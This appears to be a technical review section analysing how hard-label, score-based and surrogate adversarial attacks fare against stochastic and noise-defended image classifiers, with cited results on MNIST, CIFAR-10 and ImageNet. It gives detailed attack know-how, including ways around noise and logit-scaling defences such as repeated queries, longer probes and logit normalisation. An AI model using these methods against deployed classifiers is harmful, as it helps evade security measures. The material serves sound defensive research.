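When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a fixed share of an MNIST network's labels at random, the boundary didn't move at all and the noise was the same everywhere. They ran the Boundary Attack on 500 images, along with HopSkipJump, a more efficient hard-label attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019). They also ran a version of each attack that sent every query three times and took the majority answer. The median border distances, again in hundredths of the rescaled unit, were:

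| Labels changed | Boundary Attack | Boundary Attack, majority of three | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 15.58 | 15.60 | 2.16 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 15.84 | 15.90 | 3.67 | 1.32 |

Without noise, the Boundary Attack found the closest adversarial images. With 5% of labels changed, its images were about seven times as far from the originals as HopSkipJump's. Variation between images doesn't explain the change, since the 40th and 60th percentiles rose from 0.38 and 0.55 without noise to 13.66 and 16.94 with 5%. Doubling the noise to 10% made hardly any further difference, which suggests that the attack had already failed about as badly as it could.

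Occasional wrong answers are therefore enough to make the attack fail, even when the boundary is stable and 19 out of 20 answers are right.

Changing labels at random also makes false acceptances, the harmful kind of error, nine times as likely as false rejections. The attack counts any label other than the correct class as adversarial, so when a candidate really belongs to the correct class, every changed label causes a false acceptance. The probability of this is 5%. When a candidate is really adversarial, a changed label causes a false rejection only if it happens to be the correct class, which is one of nine possibilities, so the probability is about 0.6%.

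### Why a majority of three didn't help

If each answer is wrong with probability 0.05, a majority of three is wrong when at least two of the three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

Voting thus cuts the error from 5% to about 0.7%, assuming the attacker only counts whether each answer is the correct class. The voting attack used a median of 82,716 queries, or about 27,500 decisions. With a 0.7% error rate, up to about 200 of those decisions could still be false acceptances, compared with almost 1,400 without voting. The real numbers must be lower because only candidates in the correct class can produce a false acceptance.

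But one false acceptance can be enough to trap the attack, so the timing of the first one matters more. The chance of at least one false acceptance passes 50% after 14 candidates from the correct class without voting, and after 96 with voting. If about half of all candidates fall in the correct class, the first false acceptance with voting is more likely than not to happen within about 200 decisions, which is less than 1% of the run.

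By then, the Boundary Attack has usually made little progress. When Chen and colleagues ran it on their own deterministic MNIST network, the median L2 distance to the original was 6.14 after 1,000 queries, 5.45 after 5,000 and 1.50 after 20,000. An attack that gets stuck in its first few hundred decisions would stay close to its starting distance with or without voting, which fits the nearly identical results of 15.58 and 15.60. To confirm this explanation, a researcher would have to record the true class of every image the attack accepts.

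More repetition would eventually overcome this kind of noise. With nine queries per decision, the error rate falls to about 0.003%, and we would expect fewer than one false acceptance in 27,500 decisions. The attack would then need about 250,000 queries per image.

Unlike the noise in the label test, the noise in Tan and colleagues' stochastic networks flips labels more often closer to the expected boundary. The Boundary Attack should therefore be less likely to make an error than in the label test while it is far from the boundary, and much more likely to once it arrives. But an error close to the boundary moves the image only slightly into the correct class, and it may take many such errors to move it deeper.

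The distances on MNIST are consistent with the attack failing early. For the three binary stochastic networks, it returned images roughly as far from the originals as those from Chen and colleagues' Boundary Attack after its first few thousand queries, although the networks and settings differ.

### HopSkipJump's three steps

The Boundary Attack gets little information from each rejected candidate. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use the network's answers on those candidates as well. After 1,000 queries to a deterministic CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.56 from the original images, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. Each round of HopSkipJump has three steps.

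The first is a binary search for the boundary. The attack queries the image halfway between an adversarial image and the original. If the answer is "adversarial", the boundary must lie in the half nearer the original, and otherwise in the other half. The attack keeps halving the remaining interval and returns the closest image to the original that received an "adversarial" answer. For images with d pixel values, it stops when the interval is d^(−3/2) of its starting length. On MNIST that is about 1/22,000, which takes 15 queries.

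Next, the attack estimates the gradient, the direction that leads most directly across the boundary. It makes B probes around the boundary image x, each a short step δ in a random direction u_b, and computes

estimate = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where φ is +1 if the target misclassifies the probe and −1 if it doesn't. Directions that lead into the adversarial region count positively and the others negatively, so the average points across the boundary. (Here δ is much shorter than in the Boundary Attack, at 1/d of the current distance.) The first round uses 100 probes and round t uses 100√t.

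Finally, the attack takes a long step in the estimated direction, into the adversarial region, and queries the new image. If the label is correct, the attack halves the step and tries again until the target misclassifies the result. The next round starts with a new binary search from that image.

### One wrong answer in the binary search

If the original image is at position 0, the adversarial image at 1 and the boundary at 0.3, the attack first queries 0.5 and correctly learns that it is adversarial. It then queries 0.25, which belongs to the original's class, but the target returns a wrong label. The search continues between 0 and 0.25, where there is no boundary. Every correct label now moves the lower end of the interval up, so the search converges on 0.25 and returns it as the boundary. The error is 0.05 of the line, about 1,000 times the intended precision. If the target had instead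 mislabelled 0.5 as the original's class, the search would have ended just above 0.5, which is adversarial but far from the boundary.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify this sensitivity as one reason HopSkipJump fails under noise. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) reports the same problem with randomized smoothing, where the binary search results cluster around the boundary only if the defence pools many noisy copies of the input for each answer. Otherwise, the misplaced starting point distorts the gradient estimate. The estimate itself tolerates noise well. When the search result was on the boundary, the directions estimated with and without smoothing agreed closely, provided that the attacker's probes varied more than the defence's noise.

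The harm carries over into the other two steps. An MNIST probe is 1/784 of the current distance long, so a boundary 0.05 of that distance away along the line is about 39 probe lengths away. Nearly all probes land in the correct class, so the attack can't use them to locate the boundary. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* notes that HopSkipJump sometimes crashes at this point because every probe receives the same answer.

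If the attack doesn't crash, it steps in a roughly random direction and then halves the step until the target returns a wrong label. Against a deterministic target this always succeeds, because the attack starts from an adversarial image and a small enough step stays adversarial. From inside the correct class, however, small steps stay in that class, so the halving usually ends only when the target makes another error. At a 5% flip rate, that takes 20 queries on average. By the 20th query, the step has shrunk to about 1/500,000 of its original length, so the next round begins almost exactly where the last one did, with both ends of the search line in the correct class.

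### Why HopSkipJump suffers less

With 5% of labels changed, HopSkipJump's median border distance rose 3.5-fold, while the Boundary Attack's rose 34-fold. Part of the reason is that HopSkipJump bases far fewer decisions on a single answer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran their attacks for 32 rounds, for which the formula for the number of probes gives about 12,300 gradient probes, out of a median total of 12,844 queries. HopSkipJump averages the answers to these probes, so one wrong answer changes the result only slightly. Only the remaining 500 or so queries, mostly in the binary searches, can send the attack to the wrong place by themselves.

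HopSkipJump also makes its progress earlier than the Boundary Attack. On Chen and colleagues' MNIST network, its median distance was 2.46 after 1,000 queries and 1.48 after 20,000, so a run that gets stuck after a few rounds has already made much of its progress.

This also explains why voting helped here. If half of the 15 queries in a search fall in the correct class, a 5% flip rate produces a wrong answer in about one search in three, and the first bad search comes around round 3. With a majority vote over three queries, this falls to about one search in 19, so the attack typically gets through more than half of its 32 rounds before its first bad search. With voting, the attack reached a median border distance of 0.75, only a little above the 0.59 it reached without noise, but voting tripled the number of queries to about 42,000.

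Other hard-label attacks have a similar weakness. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a family of attacks that search for the direction in which the boundary is closest. The attack stores the shortest distance found so far and tests each new direction at that distance. If the label doesn't change, it drops the direction; if it does, a binary search finds the new shortest distance. If noise flips one label during the binary search, the attack can record a distance shorter than the true one in any direction. Even if noise flips no later labels, the attack would then reject every new direction, including ones better than its current one.

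## How much noise does it take to hide the target's response to a probe?

Noise added to the image or to a network's activations can be too weak to disturb ordinary use and still ruin an attack, because attackers learn from probes that can be smaller than the noise. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that protection depends on the ratio of noise size to probe size. Their defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image at every query and runs the network once per query.

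### One probe, two noise draws

Suppose first that the attacker sees scores. Let f(x) be the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The attacker wants to make it negative. A probe adds μu to the image, where u is a list of random values from a standard normal distribution, one for each pixel value, and μ sets the size. The defence adds νv in the same way. To learn whether the probe helps, the attacker compares two answers, each with its own noise:

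f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

Over such short distances, f is close to linear, with some gradient g. The difference is then approximately

μ(g·u) + ν(g·v₁ − g·v₂)

The first term, the signal, has a typical size of μ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The second term, the noise, has a typical size of √2 ν‖g‖, because the variances of two independent draws add. The noise is therefore √2 ν/μ times as large as the signal. The gradient cancels, so making the network steeper doesn't change how well input noise hides its response.

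In one of their main tests, Qin and colleagues used μ = 0.001 and ν = 0.02 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The signal was then about 1/28 of the noise. Averaging n repetitions shrinks the noise by √n, so it takes about 800 repetitions, or 1,600 queries, to bring the two level. Even then, the attacker gets the sign of the change wrong one time in four. In the linear case, the chance of a wrong sign is arctan(√2 ν/μ)/π:

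| ν/μ | Noise relative to signal | Chance of a wrong sign | Repetitions to bring them level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 4% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 30% | 2 |
| 10 | 14 | 48% | 200 |
| 20 | 28 | 49% | 800 |

The chance of a wrong comparison can't exceed one half, so once the noise is about 10 times as large as the target's response, adding more hardly makes a single comparison less reliable. It does keep increasing the number of repetitions needed to detect the response.

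Qin and colleagues prove a related result without assuming linearity. For attacks that estimate gradients, their upper bound on the number of queries needed grows with (ν/μ + √2/2)², which is about 860 times its noise-free value when ν/μ is 20. Because this is an upper bound, an attack may need far fewer queries.

### Longer probes

An attacker who suspects noise can lengthen the probes. In the linear case, a gradient estimate built from many random probes needs 1 + 2(ν/μ)² times as many probes as it would without noise. With ν = 0.02, lengthening the probes from μ = 0.001 to μ = 0.01 reduces that factor from 801 to 9.

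The experiments by Qin and colleagues are consistent with this. NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from scores at random nearby points, almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when the probe length and the noise level were both 0.01. It failed more often when the probes were shorter and the noise stayed the same.

An attacker can't keep lengthening the probes, because f is linear only over short distances. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lengthening NES's probes from 0.01 to 0.05 raised its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender needs noise that is large compared with any probe that still gives a useful gradient, but small enough to preserve clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.

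### The uncertain zone around the boundary

A hard-label attacker cannot see score changes, so we compare the size of the probe with the width of the zone in which labels are uncertain. Suppose the boundary is locally flat and an image lies at distance t from it. Gaussian input noise of size ν moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation ν. The flip rate is then Φ(−t/ν), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 50% on the boundary, 16% at a distance of ν and 2% at a distance of 2ν.

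When ν = 0.02, a probe that moves an image from the boundary 0.001 into the adversarial region raises the chance of an adversarial label from 50% to only 52%. The attacker must average about 630 answers to reduce the random variation to the size of that two-point difference. An attacker who sees scores needs a similar number, so seeing scores hardly helps once the noise is much larger than the probe. An attacker who sees only labels must still find the boundary first. A probe that moves the image by 2ν gets the label for its side of the boundary 98% of the time, which is why PopSkipJump uses longer probes.

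The zone can be narrow compared with the distance from the original image to the boundary. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, measured how often labels flipped under the same kind of defence on CIFAR-10. With noise of 0.001, the label flipped on 0.2% of unaltered images, but on 13% to 31% of queries from four hard-label attacks. With noise of 0.01, the figures were 2.1% and 19% to 39%.

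If the noise enters at a hidden layer, the gradient no longer cancels. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* derives the corresponding ratio for scores, which is √2 ν/μ times the margin's steepness with respect to the hidden activations, divided by its steepness with respect to the pixels. On VGG19, this steepness ratio rose when the researchers moved images one step towards misclassification, so the same noise should obstruct an attack more as the attack progresses.

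The binary stochastic networks of Tan and colleagues also have noise in their hidden layers, but their hidden units jump between 0 and 1, so a theory of small Gaussian noise describes them only roughly. Tan and colleagues don't report flip rates at different distances from the boundary, which would show how wide the uncertain zone is.

### Results against hard-label attacks

Byun and colleagues tested eight attacks in all. Four used hard labels: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, and two others that also estimate directions from labels near the boundary, Sign-OPT and GeoDA. An attack succeeded if it found an adversarial image within an L2 distance of 1 on CIFAR-10 or 5 on ImageNet. The attacker had 10,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 20,000 on ImageNet. The share of images on which each attack succeeded was:

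| Dataset and attack | No noise | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 84.6% | 61.3% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 89.2% | 81.9% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT | 91.2% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-10, GeoDA | 76.5% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| ImageNet, Sign-OPT | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet, GeoDA | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |

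The noise reduced clean accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.34% without noise, 91.33% with noise of 0.001 and 90.57% with noise of 0.01. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 76.13%, 76.10% and 75.47%.

These results are directly relevant to the networks of Tan and colleagues. Byun and colleagues kept the trained weights and added noise only at prediction time. Noise of 0.001 is far too small to move the expected boundary much, yet it cut Sign-OPT's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 23%. As in the label-noise test of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the attack usually failed even though the classifier was practically as easy to fool as before.

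Noise of 0.001 was enough to stop Sign-OPT and GeoDA, but the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump still succeeded on most CIFAR-10 images. Differences in probe length could explain this, but Byun and colleagues didn't vary the probes.

More noise doesn't always protect the network better. On CIFAR-10, doubling the noise from 0.01 to 0.02 raised HopSkipJump's success rate from 22.7% to 30.1% and lowered clean accuracy to 87.56%. The noisier network makes more mistakes even without an attack, and some of these may have counted as successful attacks.

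The randomized-features study also tested SignFlip, a hard-label attack that repeatedly shrinks the perturbation and reverses the sign of randomly chosen parts of it. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 without noise kept 20.5% accuracy under this attack. Input noise raised that to 85.5%, and noise in the hidden features raised it to 82.5%. For VGG19, the corresponding figures were 6.4%, 86.0% and 76.5%. The noise lowered clean accuracy by between 3 and 6 percentage points.

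### Results against score-based attacks

Score-based attacks usually need fewer queries, and the effect of noise on them varies more. Byun and colleagues tested three on ImageNet with 20,000 queries. SimBA tries one small change at a time and keeps those that lower the correct class's score. Noise of 0.01 cut its success rate from 74.4% to 10.0%. The same noise cut the success rate of a SimBA version that changes broad patterns instead of single pixels from 95.2% to 10.4%. For Bandit, which estimates gradients and reuses earlier estimates, the rate fell from 98.4% to 16.4%.

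The eighth attack, Subspace, takes its search directions from other trained networks. Noise of 0.01 reduced its success rate only from 100% to 61.2%. An attacker who already has good directions depends less on the target's response to probes.

Qin and colleagues tested seven score-based attacks with 10,000 queries and, for most of them, an L-infinity cap of 0.05. Noise of 0.02 lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 74.9% to 73.0% on an ImageNet network. They tuned each attack's probe size and let it average up to ten responses. Under these conditions, the noise lowered the success rate of NES on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 95%. The rate for Square, which changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that lower the margin, fell from 98% to 88%, and the rate for Bandit fell from 97% to 52%.

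They also fine-tuned the network on noisy images to help it tolerate noise of 0.05. This cut NES's success rate to 48% and Square's to 62%, and clean accuracy was 92.4%. Noise also added to the protection from adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. Square's success rate fell from 50% with adversarial training alone to 27% with both.

The randomized-features study compared noise added at different places in the network, tuning each version to lose about the same clean accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 VGG19 that lost about 2 percentage points, accuracy after 10,000 queries of the Square attack was 27.1% with input noise and 58.4% with feature noise. On DeiT, a transformer, the two were nearly the same, at 67.6% and 67.9%. Against the SignFlip attack, input noise did better on both networks tested.

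### What averaging recovers

The obvious reply to noise is to send each query several times and average the scores, or take the majority label. Qin and colleagues tested this with μ = 0.001 for NES and a fixed total of 10,000 queries, so more repetition left fewer steps. The share of images on which each attack succeeded was:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no repeats | CIFAR-10, average of 10 | ImageNet, no repeats | ImageNet, average of 10 |
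|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 51.6% | 55.7% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Bandit | 30.4% | 45.7% | 39.6% | 51.0% |
| Square | 69.9% | 87.9% | 64.7% | 82.9% |

The linear model explains why NES gains so little from repeating probes. Ten repetitions reduce the noise from 28 times the signal to 9 times, which is still more than enough to hide the response to one probe. NES also averages over many probes already, and when the noise is much larger than the signal, ten new probes improve its gradient estimate about as much as ten repeats of one. Square makes a yes-or-no decision on each candidate, so a more reliable comparison helps it directly.

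Averaging the target's responses over unlimited repetitions of a probe would remove the randomness altogether. Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has limited value even then, because part of their error bound doesn't shrink with repetition, but that part must come from their method of proof.

Byun and colleagues argue instead that a network's average output under noise differs from its output without noise, because the network isn't linear. Their example is F(x) = x·x, where noise of size σ raises the average by dσ² for an image with d pixel values. But this rise is the same at every x, so it cancels when the attacker compares two images. More generally, the attacker is trying to find the noisy network's expected boundary, which the averages do reveal.

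Their experiment with HopSkipJump gives some support to both sides. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01, the attack succeeded on these shares of images:

| Total queries per image | No repeats | Majority of 5 | Majority of 10 | Majority of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

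With a budget of 10,000 queries, repeating probes wasted queries. Above 50,000, the attack without repeats had almost stopped improving, while the version that took the majority of 20 responses to each probe was still improving. The noise therefore greatly increased the number of queries needed but didn't set a fixed limit on the attack's success.

The flip rate during the attack rose from 19% without repeats to 41% with a majority of 20. Byun and colleagues also take this as evidence that repetition fails, but it more likely means that repetition helps, because an attack that stays close to the boundary will meet more flips. Without repeats, the flip rate in the longer runs was only 12%, as we would expect if the attack had drifted away from the boundary.

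Feature noise is also vulnerable to averaging. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet50, the Square attack with 10,000 queries reduced accuracy to 13.3% with input noise and 21.1% with feature noise when it averaged ten answers. Without averaging, the same number of queries left accuracy at about 50%, though the noise settings were slightly different.

### Defences that change only the scores

Three papers from 2026 retest or criticise these defences and propose replacements that alter the scores but keep the winning class. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits (the raw class scores) by one random positive number at each query. They compared this with earlier noise defences on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using 1,000 steps of Square:

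| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Square succeeds, no repeats | Square succeeds, average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.78 | 56.8% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.44 | 57.0% | 74.2% |
| Feature noise | 0.64 | 58.9% | 71.6% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.44 | 56.5% | 69.9% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36.3% | 42.5% |

In a separate test by Dashtbani and colleagues on VGG-16 with input noise of 0.02, NES succeeded on 88.8% of images. Qin and colleagues had measured 51.6% with the same architecture, noise, L-infinity cap and query limit. Dashtbani and colleagues don't list NES's probe size, but a larger probe could produce such a gap.

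Random scaling resists averaging better than the noise defences do, but an attacker may have a better option than averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the target returns the scaled logits themselves. The attacker could then divide each logit vector by its norm, which removes the random factor with a single query.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, object to random defences because attackers can average the randomness away. Their deterministic method adjusts the probabilities for each image so that the gradient an attacker would estimate from them points away from the useful direction.

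With 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they found that input noise of 0.01 cut the success rate of an L2 version of Bandit from 82.7% to 11.6%, but cut that of an L-infinity version of Square only from 99.4% to 80.5%. With their own method, the success rates were 0.9% and 30.7%. The noise's weaker effect on Square is consistent with the ratio between the noise and the target's response, since Square changes whole patches of pixels at once.

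Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) show in *Dashed Line Defense* how a deterministic score defence can fail. AAA, a defence from 2022, alters the reported margin so that in places it rises as the true margin falls. Their adaptive attack switches between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever it stops making progress. This cut accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their replacement defence divides the margin into many narrow bands and reverses the direction of the reported margin in some of them. They report that it outperforms Random Noise Defense, which also lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

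None of the three new methods protects against a hard-label attack. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this for random scaling, and Fu and colleagues write that their method "neither helps nor harms" in that setting. The same follows for the method of Javeri and colleagues, since it also preserves the winning class. AAA gave no protection against the hard-label attack SignFlip in the randomized-features study, where ResNet50 kept 20.4% accuracy with AAA and 20.5% without it. The Boundary Attack would receive the same labels from a network with any of these defences as from the undefended network.

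## Why do attacks built on a surrogate miss a stochastic target?

A surrogate attack uses the target's outputs only to train a second network, then runs on that network. Unlike the Boundary Attack, it can't be trapped by a single wrong label. Randomness can still corrupt the training labels, blur the boundary the surrogate has to copy, and change the target between queries. But surrogate attacks also miss deterministic targets, often because the two networks have different architectures or the perturbation is too small. These causes don't depend on randomness and may explain much of what Tan and colleagues saw.

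### How the attacker trains the surrogate

The method depends on transfer, which Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, describe as common even between models with different architectures or training sets, as long as both perform the same task. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built an attack on this that needs only hard labels:

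1. The attacker collects a few seed images of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. The attacker sends every image to the target and records the label.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. From each image x, the attacker makes a new one, x + λ · sign(∇F_c(x)). Here c is the label that the target gave, F_c is the surrogate's score for that class, and λ sets the size of the step.
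5. The attacker adds the new images, which doubles the set, and returns to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the finished surrogate and submits the resulting images to the target.

Step 4 places new images along the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, where extra labels are most useful. When Papernot and colleagues chose the new images with random Gaussian noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

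They tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier for them and returned only labels. Starting from 150 MNIST images, the surrogate reached 81.2% accuracy after six rounds. They then attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which is BIM with a single step. When the attack changed pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.2% of the images. When they started instead from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate was only 67.0% accurate, but the target still misclassified 78.7%. A surrogate can therefore be useful even if it classifies fairly poorly, as long as its gradients point in roughly the same directions as the target's.

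Tan and colleagues used the same procedure with five rounds and a step of 0.1. Their seeds were 20% of the test images (2,000 for MNIST or CIFAR-10). If every round doubled the set, it grew to 64,000 images, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the MetaMind attack. A shortage of labels is therefore not the obvious reason for their lower success rates.

### What the randomness does to training

In the one-neuron network from earlier, a target that averages ten passes returns the wrong label on 26.7% of queries at x = 0.2. Surrogate training is robust to such errors because it pools all the labels. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the surrogate's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. With enough labels around x = 0.2, the surrogate would learn to give class A a probability of about 73% there, and it would give the two classes equal probability at x = 0, the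 expected boundary.

A wrong label also sends the synthetic image of step 4 in the wrong direction. But the attacker queries the target for the new image's label, so the error doesn't carry over to the next round. Noisy labels increase the amount of data the attacker needs, but they don't push the surrogate's boundary consistently to one side, at least if the surrogate is flexible enough to fit the label frequencies.

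But the labels are least informative near the expected boundary, where the attack depends on the surrogate's shape. Tan and colleagues point to the high-variance zones around the boundary as an obstacle to training surrogates. The attacker can use a longer perturbation to compensate for a surrogate boundary that is slightly too near or too far, but if the boundary is tilted, the perturbation will point in the wrong direction.

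### Architecture causes misses without any randomness

Papernot and colleagues trained nine surrogates with different architectures against one deterministic MNIST network. With pixel changes of up to 0.4, attacks built on the surrogate that shared the target's architecture fooled the target on 75.7% of images. The other eight surrogates had success rates between 43.5% and 66.0%, with the lowest for the one that had no convolutional layers. Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited because most of the gap closed at larger perturbations, but at 0.4 the gap was 10 to 32 percentage points even though none of the networks had any randomness.

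This matters for Tan and colleagues' comparison because their ResNet18 surrogate had the same layout as only one of the three targets, the stochastic binarized network.

Targets whose output changes in jumps are also hard to imitate. After nine rounds, a neural-network surrogate agreed with a decision tree on only 63% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% for four other kinds of classifier. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree's discontinuous output may be the reason. The output of a binarized network that uses the sign rule also changes in jumps. But the average output of a random binary unit varies smoothly with its input, so the stochastic version might be easier to imitate in this respect. Running the surrogate attack on the sign-rule network would have tested this, but Tan and colleagues didn't do so.

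### When a fresh draw makes an attack fail

A stochastic target draws new random values when the attacker submits the finished image. Däubener and Fischer worked out when this makes an attack fail, starting with a linear classifier, whose scores are randomly weighted sums of the pixel values.

Suppose the attacker computes a perturbation δ from one set of draws, and the target classifies x + δ with another. Both sets of draws classify the original image correctly. For the target's draws, let m be the margin of the correct class over some other class, and let g be the gradient that points in the direction in which this margin falls fastest. If α is the angle between δ and g, the perturbation lowers the margin by ‖δ‖ · ‖g‖ · cos α. The attack fails exactly when, for every other class, either cos α is zero or negative, or

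m / (‖g‖ · cos α) > ‖δ‖

The left-hand side is the distance to the target's boundary in the direction of the attack. With a margin of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, it depends only on the angle:

| Cosine | Angle | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 2 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 10 |
| 0 or less | 90° or more | never reached |

A perturbation of length 1.5 succeeds in the first case and fails in all the others. A white-box attacker can always choose a cosine of 1 against a deterministic linear classifier, but when the classifier is stochastic, the attacker's gradient almost never matches the target's.

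A second theorem allows for curved boundaries. If the gradient of each class score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the attack is certain to fail when

m / (‖g‖ · cos α + L‖δ‖/2) > ‖δ‖

This condition is sufficient but not necessary for an attack to fail. With a cosine of 0.5 and L = 1, an attack of length 0.8 must fail because the left-hand side is 1.11. At length 1.5 the left-hand side is 0.8, so the theorem does not guarantee failure, although the attack would still fail on a linear classifier.

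In practice the curved condition is very conservative. Däubener and Fischer checked both conditions on a Bayesian network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with noise added to the input to keep L at or below 20. As the perturbations grew, the share of images that met the curved condition fell towards zero. The share that met the linear condition closely matched the network's actual accuracy under attack while the perturbations were short.

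### Gradient variance and the number of passes

The angle between the two gradients depends on how much the gradient varies from one pass to the next. Each gradient is a fixed mean plus a random deviation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two independent deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the gradients are too when the deviations are large compared with the mean. Däubener and Fischer didn't derive an exact formula for the angle, but in their simulations in 1,000 dimensions it grew with the variance and shrank as the mean got longer.

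A rough formula is enough to see the effect of averaging. Let R be the total variance of a single-pass gradient divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. If the attacker averages A passes and the target averages T, then

cos α ≈ 1 / √((1 + R/A)(1 + R/T))

For R = 10, a margin of 1 and a mean gradient of length 1, this gives:

| Passes the attacker averages | Cosine, target uses 1 pass | Cosine, target averages 10 | Length at which the average margin reaches zero |
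|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1 |

The length in the last column is the same whether the target uses one pass or ten. Averaging brings the target's gradient closer to the attacker's direction, but it also shortens that gradient by removing random deviations. Däubener and Fischer prove that these two effects cancel on average.

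Their experiments support this. They attacked three pairs of networks with a one-step gradient attack computed from 100 passes, and varied only the number of passes that the target averaged. The second network in each pair gives more variable predictions. They call a network an "infinite mixture" if it draws its weights at random, like a Bayesian network, but is trained with a different objective.

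| Network | Dataset | Accuracy under attack, 1 pass | Accuracy under attack, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | FashionMNIST | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture | FashionMNIST | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Input noise, variance 0.05 | FashionMNIST | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| Input noise, variance 0.1 | FashionMNIST | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout, 30% | CIFAR-10 | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Dropout, 60% | CIFAR-10 | 47.2% | 47.0% |

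The number of passes hardly matters, except for the infinite mixture, where more passes also raised accuracy on unaltered images. In every pair the more variable network resisted the attack better, as the theory predicts. But the networks in each pair were also trained differently, and the more variable ones had slightly shorter mean gradients (16% shorter in the dropout pair), which would make even a deterministic network harder to fool.

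For a CIFAR-100 network with random weights in its last layer, raising the number of passes per attack from one to ten increased the average cosine from 0.20 to 0.27 and cut accuracy from 48.0% to 43.9%. An attack with many steps already averages over networks to some extent, because it draws a new one at each step. This helps explain why BIM, with its 100 steps, broke the stochastic networks of Tan and colleagues so easily when it had access to their gradients.

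Däubener and Fischer conclude that more sampling can reduce a stochastic network's advantage but never remove it, because the target's own draw keeps the angle above zero. This is true of the angle, but the last column of the table suggests that the defender is less protected than this implies. With unlimited passes, the perturbation length settles at 1, the distance to the expected boundary. An attacker with enough passes therefore needs a perturbation that is, on average, no longer than the one needed against a deterministic network with the same boundary. The results still vary between submissions, and a somewhat longer perturbation makes them more reliable.

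### Extending the geometry to surrogates

The theorems of Däubener and Fischer concern attackers who can compute gradients on the stochastic network itself, so applying them to surrogates is an extension. Their condition for a linear classifier holds for any perturbation, so it also applies to those computed on a surrogate. Their findings about sample size don't carry over directly, because a surrogate's average gradient may point in a different direction from the target's.

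If the surrogate's direction makes an angle β with the target's mean gradient μ, the average margin reaches zero at a perturbation length of m / (‖μ‖ · cos β). Averaging more passes on the surrogate can't correct an error in the direction it learned. If cos β is 0.1, the attack needs a perturbation ten times the minimum length, whether or not the target is random.

The fresh draw also has a limited effect on the success rate. If the random variation is roughly symmetric, an image past the expected boundary should fool the target on more than half of its submissions. Carlini–Wagner images from the surrogate succeeded on only 3% to 5% of submissions to the stochastic MNIST networks, so most of them can't have reached the expected boundary. The surrogate must have given the wrong direction, or the attack must have stopped too soon. Noisy labels or the difference in architecture could have contributed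 to a wrong direction.

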